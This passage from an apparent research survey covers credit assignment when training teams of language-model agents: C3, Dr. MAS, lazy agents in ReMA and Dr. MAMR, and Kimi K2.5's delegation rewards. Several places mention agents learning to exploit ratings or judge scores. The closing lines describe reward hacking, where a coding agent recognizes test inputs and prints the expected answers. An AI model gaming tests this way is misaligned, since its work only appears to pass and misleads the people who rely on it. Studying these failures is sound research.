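The C3 training experiments use a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which writes the solution. For each problem, C3 draws two plans and four solutions for each plan. Suppose three solutions succeed under the first plan and one under the second. The first plan's credit is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, and the second plan's is −0.5. A solution's credit is its score minus the average score of the other three solutions under the same plan. Under the first plan, each successful solution gets $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, and the failed one gets $0 - 1 = -1$. This sampling takes 10 messages per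 problem, whereas eight separate runs would take 16.

C3 compares a module's message with others it might have written, so it doesn't measure whether the team needs the module. If module A always works, every message it might have written leads to an output of 1, and its credit is 0 even though it is essential. This works for training, which aims to find out which messages A should write more often, but the designer can't use these credits to decide whether to keep A.

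Chen and colleagues tested the estimates directly, which few others have done. They ran 16 new continuations from each alternative message and used the averages as a reference ranking. C3's ranking from 4 continuations correlated at 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and it stayed below C3 even when trained on up to four times as many runs. This is evidence against relying on predicted credit when a replay is possible, at least for a team of two on mathematics problems.

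Rankings of an agent's alternative messages are much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues tested reliability by dividing the continuations into two halves and comparing the rankings from each. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, the correlation between the two rankings of the first agent's messages was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten, where the ranking was close to random.

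The noise isn't the main reason. In their formula, the variance due to random continuations is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is now the number of alternative messages, $B$ the number of continuations in total, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the final score after a given message. The number of agents doesn't appear. What falls is the signal, since the variance between the true values of the first agent's messages dropped from 0.077 with two agents to 0.003 with ten. The first agent in the long chain only reads the problem, so its wording may really matter little. Even so, matching the reliability of the two-agent chain would take, by their formula, more than a hundred continuations in each half instead of two, and every continuation runs the nine agents that follow.

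Teams trained with C3 scored 82.8 per cent on MATH500, averaged over five training runs. Teams trained with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, reached 74.5, and those trained with MAPPO, which uses a critic, reached 69.3. All three methods had the same number of runs per problem and a limit of 512 tokens per message. On GSM8K, an easier set, C3 and MAGRPO both scored 93.4. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 gained 2.26 points over the untrained team on four benchmarks, while MAPPO gained 1.17. C3 also used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than MAPPO, but this comparison used only one trained model per method. The smaller gain suggests that part of C3's 8-point advantage over MAGRPO on MATH500 may have come from learning to answer within a tight limit.

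Chen and colleagues also describe a shortcut in *Stronger-MAS*, the method that trains a coder and a tester. It too samples several messages from the same point, but it scores each one immediately and continues only from the best. This avoids most of the replays but makes the result depend on how well the immediate score predicts the final one.

### Signals without replays

Some instability in training comes from the scale of the reward and has little to do with each module's contribution. In *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a verifier decides whether a question needs more evidence and calls a search agent only if it does, so the search agent tends to take part in the harder runs.

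Suppose a team makes four attempts at a question and scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the search agent took part only in the last two. Standard GRPO subtracts the average of all four scores, 0.75, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.433. The search agent gets an advantage of +0.58 for its success and −1.73 for its failure, so the failure counts three times as much. Dr. MAS uses the average and standard deviation of the scores from only the attempts in which the agent acted, both 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1.

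Feng and colleagues prove that plain GRPO can make an agent's gradient very large when its scores differ a lot from the team's. Their correction, Dr. MAS, compares each agent's scores with that agent's own average. It uses existing runs and adds almost no computation, but it doesn't estimate any agent's contribution. If agents A, B and C each act once in every run, their averages are the same as the team's, so Dr. MAS gives all three the same advantage that plain GRPO would.

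Feng and colleagues report relative improvements over plain GRPO of 5.6 per cent on mathematics and 15.2 per cent on search, which are average gains of 3.2 and 5.3 points. Most of the gain on search comes from one of the four settings, in which the team trained with plain GRPO learned never to call the search agent and its accuracy fell to 28.0 per cent, compared with 43.8 for Dr. MAS. In the other three settings the gain averaged 1.8 points. The correction therefore seems most valuable for preventing such a collapse.

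Another way to avoid replays is to ask a language model which module deserves credit. Li and colleagues also test SEPO, in which the Thinker and the Solver each rate themselves and each other. The system turns the ratings into weights that adjust a reward of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. By default, the adjustment is at most 0.2, so the ratings cannot make the reward for a wrong answer positive. After a wrong answer, the more highly rated agent receives the larger penalty.

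The results don't yet show that the ratings help. With one small model, SEPO scored 1.4 points higher than the shared-reward baseline on MATH500 and 7.5 points lower on AMC23. With a larger model, it tied the baseline on MATH500 and scored 2.5 points higher on AMC23, a difference of one test question. Li and colleagues warn that the ratings can be noisy and that agents could learn to exploit them.

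A judge outside the team can also read the record and look for the step that caused a failure. One existing method for a single model's reasoning finds the first error and treats everything after it as wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that this would be unfair to a team, because a later agent may be trying to fix the error. They propose penalizing the harmful step and rewarding the attempted fix. In successful runs, they would use a judge to divide an agent's Shapley value among its messages, so that a useful query gets more credit than a redundant one.

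Judging requires only an extra reading of each run, but the verdict is a prediction about what would have happened otherwise. In his survey of credit assignment, Zhang argues that such verdicts remain proxies until somebody checks them against real replays, because the outcome of a run doesn't show which steps were lucky. In the survey of agent teams, Zhang adds that a judge from the same model family as the agents may change along with them until its scores carry no information. A designer can guard against this by replaying a small random sample of runs and comparing the results with the judge's verdicts.

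## Training experiments in which modules stop contributing

The name "lazy agent" comes from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017). In its experiments, two players learned from one shared score, and sometimes only one of them ended up doing any work.

### The player who stays out of the way

Sunehag and colleagues explain the problem with a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. One player scores from 40 per cent of his shots and the other from 10 per cent. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.3 fewer goals on average, so training teaches him to stop shooting. He then misses the practice that might have made him as good as his teammate. Shooting carries no penalty of its own in this example, and he stops because his attempts to learn lower the score that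 both players receive.

Leaving the shooting to the better player may be sensible, but idleness is clearly wasteful in Fetch, one of the games in the experiments. Two players carry objects across a maze, and the team earns 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. They do best by taking turns, so that one collects an object while the other brings one back. In a hard version, the only route is a narrow corridor, where a player still exploring can block one who already knows the way.

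A single network that chose both players' moves had 64 combinations to choose from, since each player had eight moves, and it learned inefficient policies in which only one player was active. Value decomposition did much better across seven tasks, but in one-corridor Fetch the problem returned when each player had its own weights. Using the same weights for both players fixed it, presumably because whatever one player learned was then available to the other. When the shared network also received a label for the player it was controlling, it learned the task perfectly.

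Sunehag and colleagues trained each kind of team ten times, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. But they compared teams by score rather than by how much each player did, and every team had only two players. They expected the problem to get worse in larger teams, where most of the reward comes from other players' actions.

### A reasoning agent that stops reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case among language models in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They studied ReMA, a system for mathematics problems that Ziyu Wan and colleagues had published earlier that year. A meta-thinking agent plans the solution and monitors progress, while a reasoning agent does the calculations. The two alternate until the meta-thinking agent declares the work finished, and every turn then receives the same credit for the final answer. The agents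 have different prompts but already share the same weights, which was the fix that worked in Fetch.

In one example, the agents have to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent does the whole calculation, but it accounts for only the repeated L and gets $7!/2! = 2{,}520$. The reasoning agent sends a blank message, the meta-thinking agent ends the discussion, and the reasoning agent submits 2,520. The word also has two Es, so the right answer is $7!/(2!\,2!) = 1{,}260$. A reasoning agent that had redone the count might have caught the mistake.

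To measure how much a message matters, Zhang and colleagues block the model's attention to it. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words when it writes the next one. They block it for the whole message, in every layer, and compare the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

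$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

where, for example, $P(w)$ is the probability of the next word $w$ when the model can read the message and $Q(w)$ its probability when it can't. If there are only two possible words and the message shifts their probabilities from 50 and 50 per cent to 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.37. If the message changes nothing, it is 0.

This measures influence, which isn't the same as usefulness. A wrong step that misleads the other agent scores high, while a careful check that confirms an earlier calculation may score low because the model can still read that calculation.

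Before training, both agents had substantial influence. As ReMA trained a model with 7 billion weights (7B), the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0 per cent for the untrained pair to 74.4 per cent. That loss of three problems out of 500 is well within the range of chance, so only the influence measure provides evidence that the reasoning agent became idle.

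Zhang and colleagues also tried new prompts to get the agents to share the work. They instructed the meta-thinking agent to leave the final calculation to its partner and the reasoning agent never to send a blank reply. Accuracy rose to 75.6 per cent and the gap in influence narrowed, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

### The division by turns

ReMA's training objective divides the learning signal from each run by its number of turns, so that long runs don't dominate. Let $Z_t$ be the gradient that turn $t$ would contribute without this division, and let $T$ be the number of turns in the run. With the division, the turn contributes

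$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Zhang and colleagues compare a short run of $T_S$ turns with a long run of $T_L$ turns that begins the same way and earns the same reward. They prove that turn $t$ has a larger effect in the short run unless $Z_t$ is at least $T_L/T_S$ times as large in the long one. For example, if a two-turn run and a six-turn run both reach the right answer and are otherwise alike, a turn in the two-turn run gets three times as much reinforcement as a turn in the six-turn run. One agent can keep a run short by writing out the whole solution while the other adds nothing.

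They also claim that the division favours short runs when the answers are wrong, but their formula implies the opposite. After a wrong answer, the gradient makes the model less likely to repeat what it did, and a larger gradient has a stronger effect. Training therefore discourages each turn of a failed two-turn run three times as strongly as each turn of a failed six-turn run.

These two effects can cancel. Suppose a model makes ten two-turn runs with an idle partner and ten six-turn runs with an active one. Half of each kind succeed, and the advantages are +1 for success and −1 for failure. At any given turn, the idle runs contribute $5/2 - 5/2 = 0$ and the active runs $5/6 - 5/6 = 0$, so training favours neither. Now suppose that failed runs last one turn longer than successful ones. The idle runs then contribute $5/2 - 5/3 = 0.83$ and the active runs only $5/6 - 5/7 = 0.12$, so training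 moves towards idleness even though both kinds succeed equally often. The theorem therefore identifies a bias that can produce lazy agents, but doesn't prove that the bias always does so.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, during the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied messages consistently had fewer turns than the others. This fits their explanation, although easy problems could also produce both short runs and idle partners.

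If they are right, the reasoning agent stopped contributing because of a flaw in the training objective rather than to save effort. Holmström's explanation of free-riding doesn't apply, because neither agent was penalized for the words it produced and each already received the whole reward.

### Dr. MAMR

Zhang and colleagues call their corrected system Dr. MAMR, short for "Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right". It drops the division by the number of turns and adds two rewards, each weighted 0.1, to the usual advantage from the final answer.

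One of these rewards is for influence. The system removes a message from the record and calculates how much this lowers the probability the model assigns to the reply that followed. To reduce the effect of wording, it averages this figure over messages from other attempts that mean nearly the same thing. The method needs no new runs. Zhang and colleagues call it "Shapley-inspired", although it averages over similar messages rather than possible teams. The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, presumably by mistake, and would reward messages without influence.

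The other reward is for restarting well. Once both agents contribute, their conversations get longer, and the reasoning agent can get stuck on its own earlier mistakes. Dr. MAMR lets that agent discard what it has written and start over. The agent receives a reward if hiding the old work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and a penalty in the opposite cases.

The average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, were:

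| Model size | One agent, trained alone | Untrained pair | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.70 | 30.63 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7B | 55.08 | 50.24 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14B | 58.05 | 55.41 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

ReMA improved on the untrained pair at every model size, so its small drop on MATH500 is atypical. More seriously, its team of two did worse than one agent trained alone. Dr. MAMR outperformed the single agent, and its lead grew from 2.4 points with the smallest model to 4.4 with the largest.

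Some of that lead may have other causes. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues taught Dr. MAMR to restart by training it on worked examples into which GPT-4o had inserted mistakes followed by restarts. Some of the benchmarks are also small, so with the 14B model, Dr. MAMR's ten-point lead over the single agent on AIME24 is a difference of three problems.

To find out which changes mattered, they retrained the 7B model with one change missing at a time:

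| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| With the division by turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| Without the influence reward | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| Without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

Keeping the division lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, but so did removing the influence reward from a version without the division. Zhang and colleagues therefore report that correcting the objective reduces laziness without eliminating it. Another likely cause is that the meta-thinking agent goes first. Once it has written out a full solution, its partner can add little for training to reinforce.

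With Dr. MAMR, the reasoning agent's influence rose steadily, but this is weak evidence of better teamwork because the system rewards influence directly. The accuracy gains are stronger evidence. Training was also more stable than with ReMA, whose average reward fell to zero after 150 steps with the 7B model and collapsed after only 20 with the 3B model. Some of the late drop in the reasoning agent's influence under ReMA may therefore reflect a general breakdown in training. Adding a separate model's score for every turn made ReMA less stable, and it collapsed within 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents learning to exploit the scores.

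### Teams that did not go idle

Training two language models on one score doesn't always leave one of them idle. In the experiments for Dr. MAS, the method that compares each agent's scores with that agent's own average, Feng and colleagues trained a solver and a verifier together with plain GRPO. The pair did slightly better on mathematics than one agent trained alone, averaging 56.8 per cent with shared weights and 57.5 with separate weights, against 55.9. With a larger model, the averages were 57.8 and 58.1, against 56.6.

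The objective may explain the difference from ReMA. Feng and colleagues' version of GRPO weights every message an agent writes equally, however many turns the run took, so it lacks the division that Zhang and colleagues blame. But the models and the agents' roles also differ, and team accuracy alone can't show whether both agents contributed. A direct test would be to retrain ReMA several times with and without the division and track each agent's influence.

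Feng and colleagues' search team learned never to call its search agent, so that module stopped contributing completely. The team averaged 28.0 per cent, far below the 42.1 per cent that one agent reached when trained alone on the same tasks. The search agent dropped out because the verifier stopped calling it, not because it had learned to do less, and without any output from the search agent, training had nothing to improve.

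The failure occurred with a 7B model when each agent had its own weights. With shared weights, the same team averaged 41.5 per cent. A smaller model with separate weights averaged 34.5 per cent, against 32.5 for its single-agent counterpart. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to unusually large gradients. The agent that dropped out in Fetch was also in a team with separate weights, but ReMA shows that sharing weights doesn't always prevent this.

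Zhang's survey of agent teams lists free-riding under a shared reward among five recurring failures. The cases here suggest that the label covers several mechanisms. The Fetch player's exploration interfered with its teammate, ReMA's training objective favoured short conversations, and the search agent never got a turn.

### Branches and experts inside one network

Modules can also stop learning inside a single network, where backpropagation gives each of them an exact gradient. Consider a multimodal network, one that takes in several kinds of data, which classifies video clips with one branch for the pictures and another for the sound. In a simple version, the network adds the two branches' scores and turns the sum into a probability:

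$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{picture}}+z_{\text{sound}})}}.$$

If the correct label is 1, the usual error signal to both branches is $p - 1$. Before either branch has learned anything, both scores are 0 and the signal is −0.5. If the picture branch learns quickly and reaches a score of 4, the probability rises to 0.982 and the signal shrinks to −0.018. The sound branch then receives a signal about 28 times weaker than at the start, although it has learned nothing.

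The sound branch's small gradient is accurate on clips where the pictures already determine the answer, because sound can add almost nothing there. Where the pictures are ambiguous, the gradient stays large and the sound branch can still learn. The risk that the sound branch stays weak is greatest when the picture branch memorizes the training clips, leaving no errors to learn from. That weakness then appears only when the model is in use, for instance on a clip too dark to see.

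A designer can check for this by training the sound branch alone and comparing it with the one inside the full network. She can also train each branch on its own classification score, so that it keeps receiving an error signal. But the sound branch then learns to classify clips by itself, though the network may mainly need it to supply information that the pictures lack.

A mixture-of-experts network resembles the search team more closely. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient, so it can't improve. An early advantage can therefore grow, because an expert that gets more tokens learns faster, which can lead the router to send it even more.

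Suppose two equally able experts start with 60 and 40 of the first 100 tokens, and the router divides each later batch of 100 in proportion to the square of the number of tokens each expert has already received. The favoured expert's share rises from 60 to 69, 77 and then 83 per cent over the next three batches. When routing collapses onto a few experts in this way, the rest of the network is wasted.

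Designers prevent this by balancing the load across experts. They can add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, or adjust a bias in the router that favours experts with too few tokens. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) freeze the router and its balancing bias when they apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned to route. They use no balancing penalty, and they calculate gradients with the same experts that handled each token during the run. A frozen router can still send tokens to different experts as training changes the layers that feed into it.

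Balancing the load guarantees that every expert gets work, but two experts with equal loads may have learned the same thing, so one of them may add nothing.

### Teams of nine and sixteen

Zarov and colleagues also train larger teams. One model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who communicate through message boards and shared files. Training assigns the same advantage to everything the agents write in a run, without estimating what each agent contributed. Over 200 training steps, the average score across 16 benchmarks and four limits on the number of specialists rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

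A shared reward can therefore train a team of nine without a visible collapse, but this training included several measures against inactivity. Teams were penalized for each specialist they could have hired but didn't. In several environments, the system ignored runs that earned no reward, and a deadline made parallel work worthwhile. The hiring penalty works like load balancing among experts, since it ensures that specialists are present but not that they help.

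After training, teams with up to eight specialists beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole team recovered about four-fifths of that gain but took around three times as long. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, the team scored 23.5 per cent and the single agent 27.5. Zarov and colleagues therefore show that learning from a common advantage is possible at this size, but most of the improvement came from the extra text rather than teamwork.

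*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes another experiment with nine agents, which tested whether measuring contributions helps. Three untrained agents played one role, and three identical copies played each of the other two. Before training, the noise in an estimate based on removing an agent was 41 per cent of the noise in the shared reward with three agents. This fell to 15 per cent with six agents and 9 per cent with nine.

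With nine agents, a signal based on marginal contributions beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, under a plan fixed before any team ran. When each method used its best learning rate, the advantage was 5.5 points of accuracy, though the interval ran from 0.1 to 20.0. In teams of three, a less noisy signal did not improve results. This pattern matches the theory that noise from teammates grows with their number. It is evidence that agents learn more slowly under a shared reward, but not that they learn to be idle.

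A team's score can rise while some members contribute nothing, but some tasks rule this out. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, gave each agent a private number and asked the team for the full sorted list. Unless the team guesses, it can succeed only if every agent passes on its number or collects the others'. This gets harder as the team grows. If each transfer works 95 per cent of the time, a given agent hears from everyone else 86 per cent of the time in a team of four, but only 46 per cent in a team of sixteen.

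Jha and colleagues trained teams of four agents and tested them with up to sixteen. With eight agents, the teams solved more than 25 times as many of these problems as the strongest alternative. The alternative therefore solved at most 4 per cent of them, so the absolute gain may be smaller than the ratio makes it look. In a second task, agents searched a maze and only one had to succeed. Communication cut repeated work by nearly half. With equal token allowances, the teams beat the same number of independently trained agents by up to 9.4 percentage points.

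Their reward also includes a cost, which every agent shares:

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,u),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the fraction of the team's token allowance that it used. If four agents each use half their allowance and succeed, all of them receive 0.875. If one had written nothing and the team had still succeeded, all would have received 0.906. The reward favours an idle agent only when its work raises the team's chance of success by less than about 3.6 per cent of what it would otherwise be, in which case its silence saves the whole team more than its work was worth.

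The largest team of language models trained in these experiments had nine members, and the largest tested had sixteen. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 runs up to 100 sub-agents, but its developers trained only the orchestrator. Zhang also notes that most academic experiments train on runs of up to about a hundred steps, while Kimi's can take 1,500. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether modules would keep contributing in a team of hundreds.

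Jha and colleagues also trained agents that were each rewarded for their own success. Cooperation broke down among these agents, but not among those that shared a reward. A message uses part of the sender's token allowance and mainly helps the agent that reads it, so an agent that learns only from its own success has little reason to send one.

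## Training experiments in which modules optimize a local measure

The agents in Jha and colleagues' experiments stopped cooperating when each agent's reward depended only on its own success. Designers still have good reasons to score each module separately, because an individual score contains less noise from teammates and doesn't reward a module for another module's work. But training moves a module towards whatever raises its score, so the team can lose a lot if that score doesn't closely track the joint output.

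### Blocks that each train on their own error

Ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of the whole network, and the first block can't be updated until the error signal has come back through all the others. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, studied a way to avoid both problems. They cut an image classifier into blocks, attached a small extra classifier to each, and trained each block only on its own classifier's error. Each block is trained on the same task as the whole network, which is to classify the image correctly. But no gradient passes between blocks, so a block's training doesn't take the later blocks into account.

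On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a 32-layer network misclassified 7.37 per cent of the test images after ordinary training. Splitting the network into two separately trained blocks raised the error to 10.30 per cent, and splitting it into sixteen raised it to 24.59 per cent.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could predict the label from each layer's output. It did much better with the first block's output than with the output of the same layers in the ordinary network. But the later blocks added only slight improvements, while the ordinary network improved steadily and ended up ahead. They then trained other networks to recover the picture and its label from each layer's output. In the ordinary network, details of the picture gradually disappeared while information about the label survived. In the network with separate blocks, both kinds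 of information dropped sharply in the first few blocks, and later blocks cannot recover what earlier ones discard.

For example, a network might have to say whether two marks in a picture match, when each mark is black or white at random. The background colour gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. A first block that is too small to compare the marks can get 70 per cent right by passing on the background colour. Neither mark predicts the answer by itself, so passing on the marks doesn't reduce the block's own error, and training does nothing to preserve them. If the block drops them, the whole network can't do better than 70 per cent. Ordinary backpropagation would train the first block to keep both marks, because a later block could compare them and get every answer right.

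Wang and colleagues' remedy is a different local loss for every block except the last:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1 I(h,x) - \lambda_2 I(h,y).$$

Here $h$ is the block's output, $x$ the picture and $y$ its label. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. One small extra network estimates the first term by how well it can rebuild the picture from $h$, and another estimates the second by how well it can classify the picture from $h$. In the example, the first block would now have to keep the marks, because the picture can't be rebuilt without them. The early blocks did best with little weight on classification, and the later ones with more.

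The table gives the percentage test error on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The middle column is for an earlier method that uses a deeper local classifier but doesn't train the block to preserve the picture.

| Blocks | Simple local classifier | Deeper local classifier | Wang and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30 | 8.69 | 7.76 |
| 4 | 16.07 | 11.48 | 8.58 |
| 8 | 21.19 | 14.17 | 11.13 |
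| 16 | 24.59 | 16.21 | 12.75 |

With sixteen blocks, training them separately adds 17.22 points of error, and the new loss removes 11.84 of them. Most of that reduction, 8.38 points, already appears in the middle column. In the example, if a local classifier could compare the two marks, keeping them would lower the first block's loss. A better measure of the block's work can therefore remove much of the added error without requiring the picture to be rebuilt. Adding that requirement lowers the error by another 2 points, to 14.23. Replacing the usual classification loss with one that compares pictures with one another removes the last 1.5 points.

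The extra networks use some computation, but this doesn't explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues gave a 110-layer network with simple local classifiers enough extra layers to match the computation of their method. With sixteen blocks, the extra layers cut its error only from 18.92 to 17.35 per cent, whereas the new loss cut it to 9.90. Ordinary training reached an error of 6.50 per cent.

A network split into a few blocks can work very well if each block has a good local loss. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a 101-layer network trained in two blocks had an error of 21.85 per cent, compared with 22.03 per cent for ordinary training, and used about 40 per cent less memory. On CIFAR-10, splitting the 110-layer network into four blocks reduced memory use from 9.40 to 3.52 gigabytes and raised the error from 6.50 to 6.93 per cent. But even with the improved loss, results got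 worse as the number of blocks grew, so these experiments are not evidence that hundreds of modules could learn separately.

### An orchestrator rewarded for delegating

A local measure can also reward how a module organizes work. Zhang's survey of agent teams describes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, an agent that splits a task among others and combines their results. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how it was trained. The orchestrator has one tool for creating a subagent with its own instructions and another for assigning it a task. The subagents work in parallel, and each sends back one message.

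Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, and training treats their replies like web search results. Kimi Team froze the subagents because a final answer, right or wrong, doesn't show which of them did their jobs well. This removes the need to divide credit among the subagents and avoids the instability of training many agents at once, but it also prevents them from learning to work better together.

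Freezing a subagent keeps it from learning to be idle, but the orchestrator can still learn not to use it. Kimi Team call this serial collapse: the orchestrator ends up doing everything itself. An orchestrator that is still bad at dividing work may get worse results when it delegates, so training can discourage delegation before the orchestrator has learned to do it well. Similarly, the verifier in Feng and colleagues' system stopped calling the search agent.

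To prevent this, Kimi Team added two terms to the reward for the final result:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Alone, it would encourage what Kimi Team call spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator starts many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. They therefore added $r_{\text{finish}}$, which rewards the orchestrator when subagents complete their assigned subtasks. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the solution.

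A subagent can complete its subtask without helping, though. The following table uses invented numbers, with $\lambda_1 = 0.3$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. The parallel term is the fraction of ten available subagents that the orchestrator starts, and the finish term is the fraction of subtasks completed.

| What the orchestrator does | Chance of success | Reward without the finish term | Reward with all three terms |
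|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gives four subagents useful work, 90 per cent of it completed | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Starts ten subagents that complete nothing | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gives ten subagents trivial errands | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The finish term makes useful delegation more rewarding than starting ten subagents that complete nothing. But delegating ten trivial tasks still earns the most, because they are easy to complete, unless the added rewards are small enough for useful delegation to earn more. Kimi Team therefore reduce both weights to zero during training. In the launch post, Kimi describes this as encouraging parallel work early on and then shifting towards success at the task. The orchestrator has a reason to try delegating at first, but by the end of training it is rewarded for delegating only if that improves the result.

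Kimi Team also limited how long a run could take, using a measure they call critical steps:

$$C = \sum_t \big(m_t + \max_i s_{i,t}\big).$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes at stage $t$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents that need 10, 10, 10 and 30 steps, the count is 31. Dividing the same work evenly, at 15 steps each, lowers it to 16. Adding twenty useless subagents that each take five steps would leave it at 16. The limit therefore rewards an even division of work but doesn't discourage waste that happens in parallel.

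The training tasks also favoured delegation. Many involved searching large numbers of sources or reading long documents, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts contained no instruction to delegate. During training, the orchestrator's accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose, even as the direct reward for parallel work shrank. This suggests that delegation helped on these tasks, which is less surprising because Kimi Team chose tasks that favoured it.

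The finished team also did better than the same model working alone, scoring 78.4 per cent to the single agent's 60.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. But a single agent that discarded its history whenever it ran out of context space scored 74.9, so most of the gain on this test didn't require teammates. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the team scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7, and the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The gap was wider on Moonshot's own benchmark, which was designed to reward dividing the work. There the team scored 58.3 and the single agent 41.6. Kimi Team report no training run without the added rewards, so it is unclear how much those rewards contributed.

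A separate test suggests that the number of subagents is a poor guide to their usefulness. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents each orchestrator ran at once and how much time this saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Subagents lose time when they wait for one another or repeat work. These figures don't show that Kimi's training reward caused it to run more subagents, since a Qwen model also ran far more than most of the others.

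Other developers use similar terms, such as the hiring penalty in *Avalon-M1*. According to Zarov and colleagues, the team's reward in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash includes a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay.

### Individual, shared and mixed rewards

Freezing most of a team can reduce its performance, an effect Kimi Team didn't measure. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a team of three agents to answer questions by searching. Training only one agent sharply reduced performance, and freezing any one while training the other two also reduced it. The weakest version of the method optimized all three independently, but it also drew its training examples differently, so this isn't a clean comparison of individual and shared rewards. The result still suggests that agents benefit from learning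 together, and Zarov and colleagues cite a similar finding by Park and others.

Small individual penalties can be useful alongside a shared reward. The search agents normally received penalties for their own formatting errors as well as a reward for the final answer. Without the penalties, a team trained with MAPPO did much worse. Its F1 score, which measures how much of the answer matches the reference, fell to 35.0 per cent, and the agent that rewrote the question produced more than ten separate searches at a time. Removing the penalties did less harm when the team was trained with the method designed for it, which compares groups of attempts instead of using a critic. The penalties were therefore partly making up for poor credit assignment.

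Zhao and colleagues use a similarly modest local reward in one version of the training in *Stronger-MAS*. Every agent receives a team reward of 1 if the task succeeds and a local reward of 1 if its own message has a valid format. With the team reward weighted at 1, an agent that sends a valid message gets 2 in a successful run and 1 in a failed one. An agent can earn the local reward without helping the team, but there is little conflict between the two rewards because an invalid message rarely helps anyone. Zhao and colleagues designed this version to test how much their method depended on detailed hints, such as a reward for following the shortest path through a maze.

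Rewards that make agents compete are more dangerous. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* compared a shared reward with a winner-take-all one in eight small systems where a router chooses between agents. The winner-take-all reward led to a worse final result in all eight. The gradients in this test were exact, so noise can't have been the cause. Such a reward can do harm, for example, by giving an agent nothing for helping a teammate whose answer then wins.

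The same work tested a hybrid signal, intended to speed up learning by reducing noise, in teams of three language-model agents. Compared with a difference reward, the hybrid changed the result by −0.001, with an interval from −0.063 to 0.060, and in one run an agent's performance collapsed. In teams this small, the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid, so there was little noise to remove. Adding individual scores to a small team may therefore introduce the risk of a bad measure for little benefit.

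Zarov and colleagues also cite older experiments in which plain shared rewards worked well. In the video game StarCraft, agents that shared their weights and learned only from the team's reward performed as well as agents trained with more elaborate methods of assigning credit. Agents trained in the same way to play hide-and-seek developed a division of labour.

### Scores that agents learn to game

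Language-model agents are especially good at raising a score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding agent trained on automatic tests might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers.

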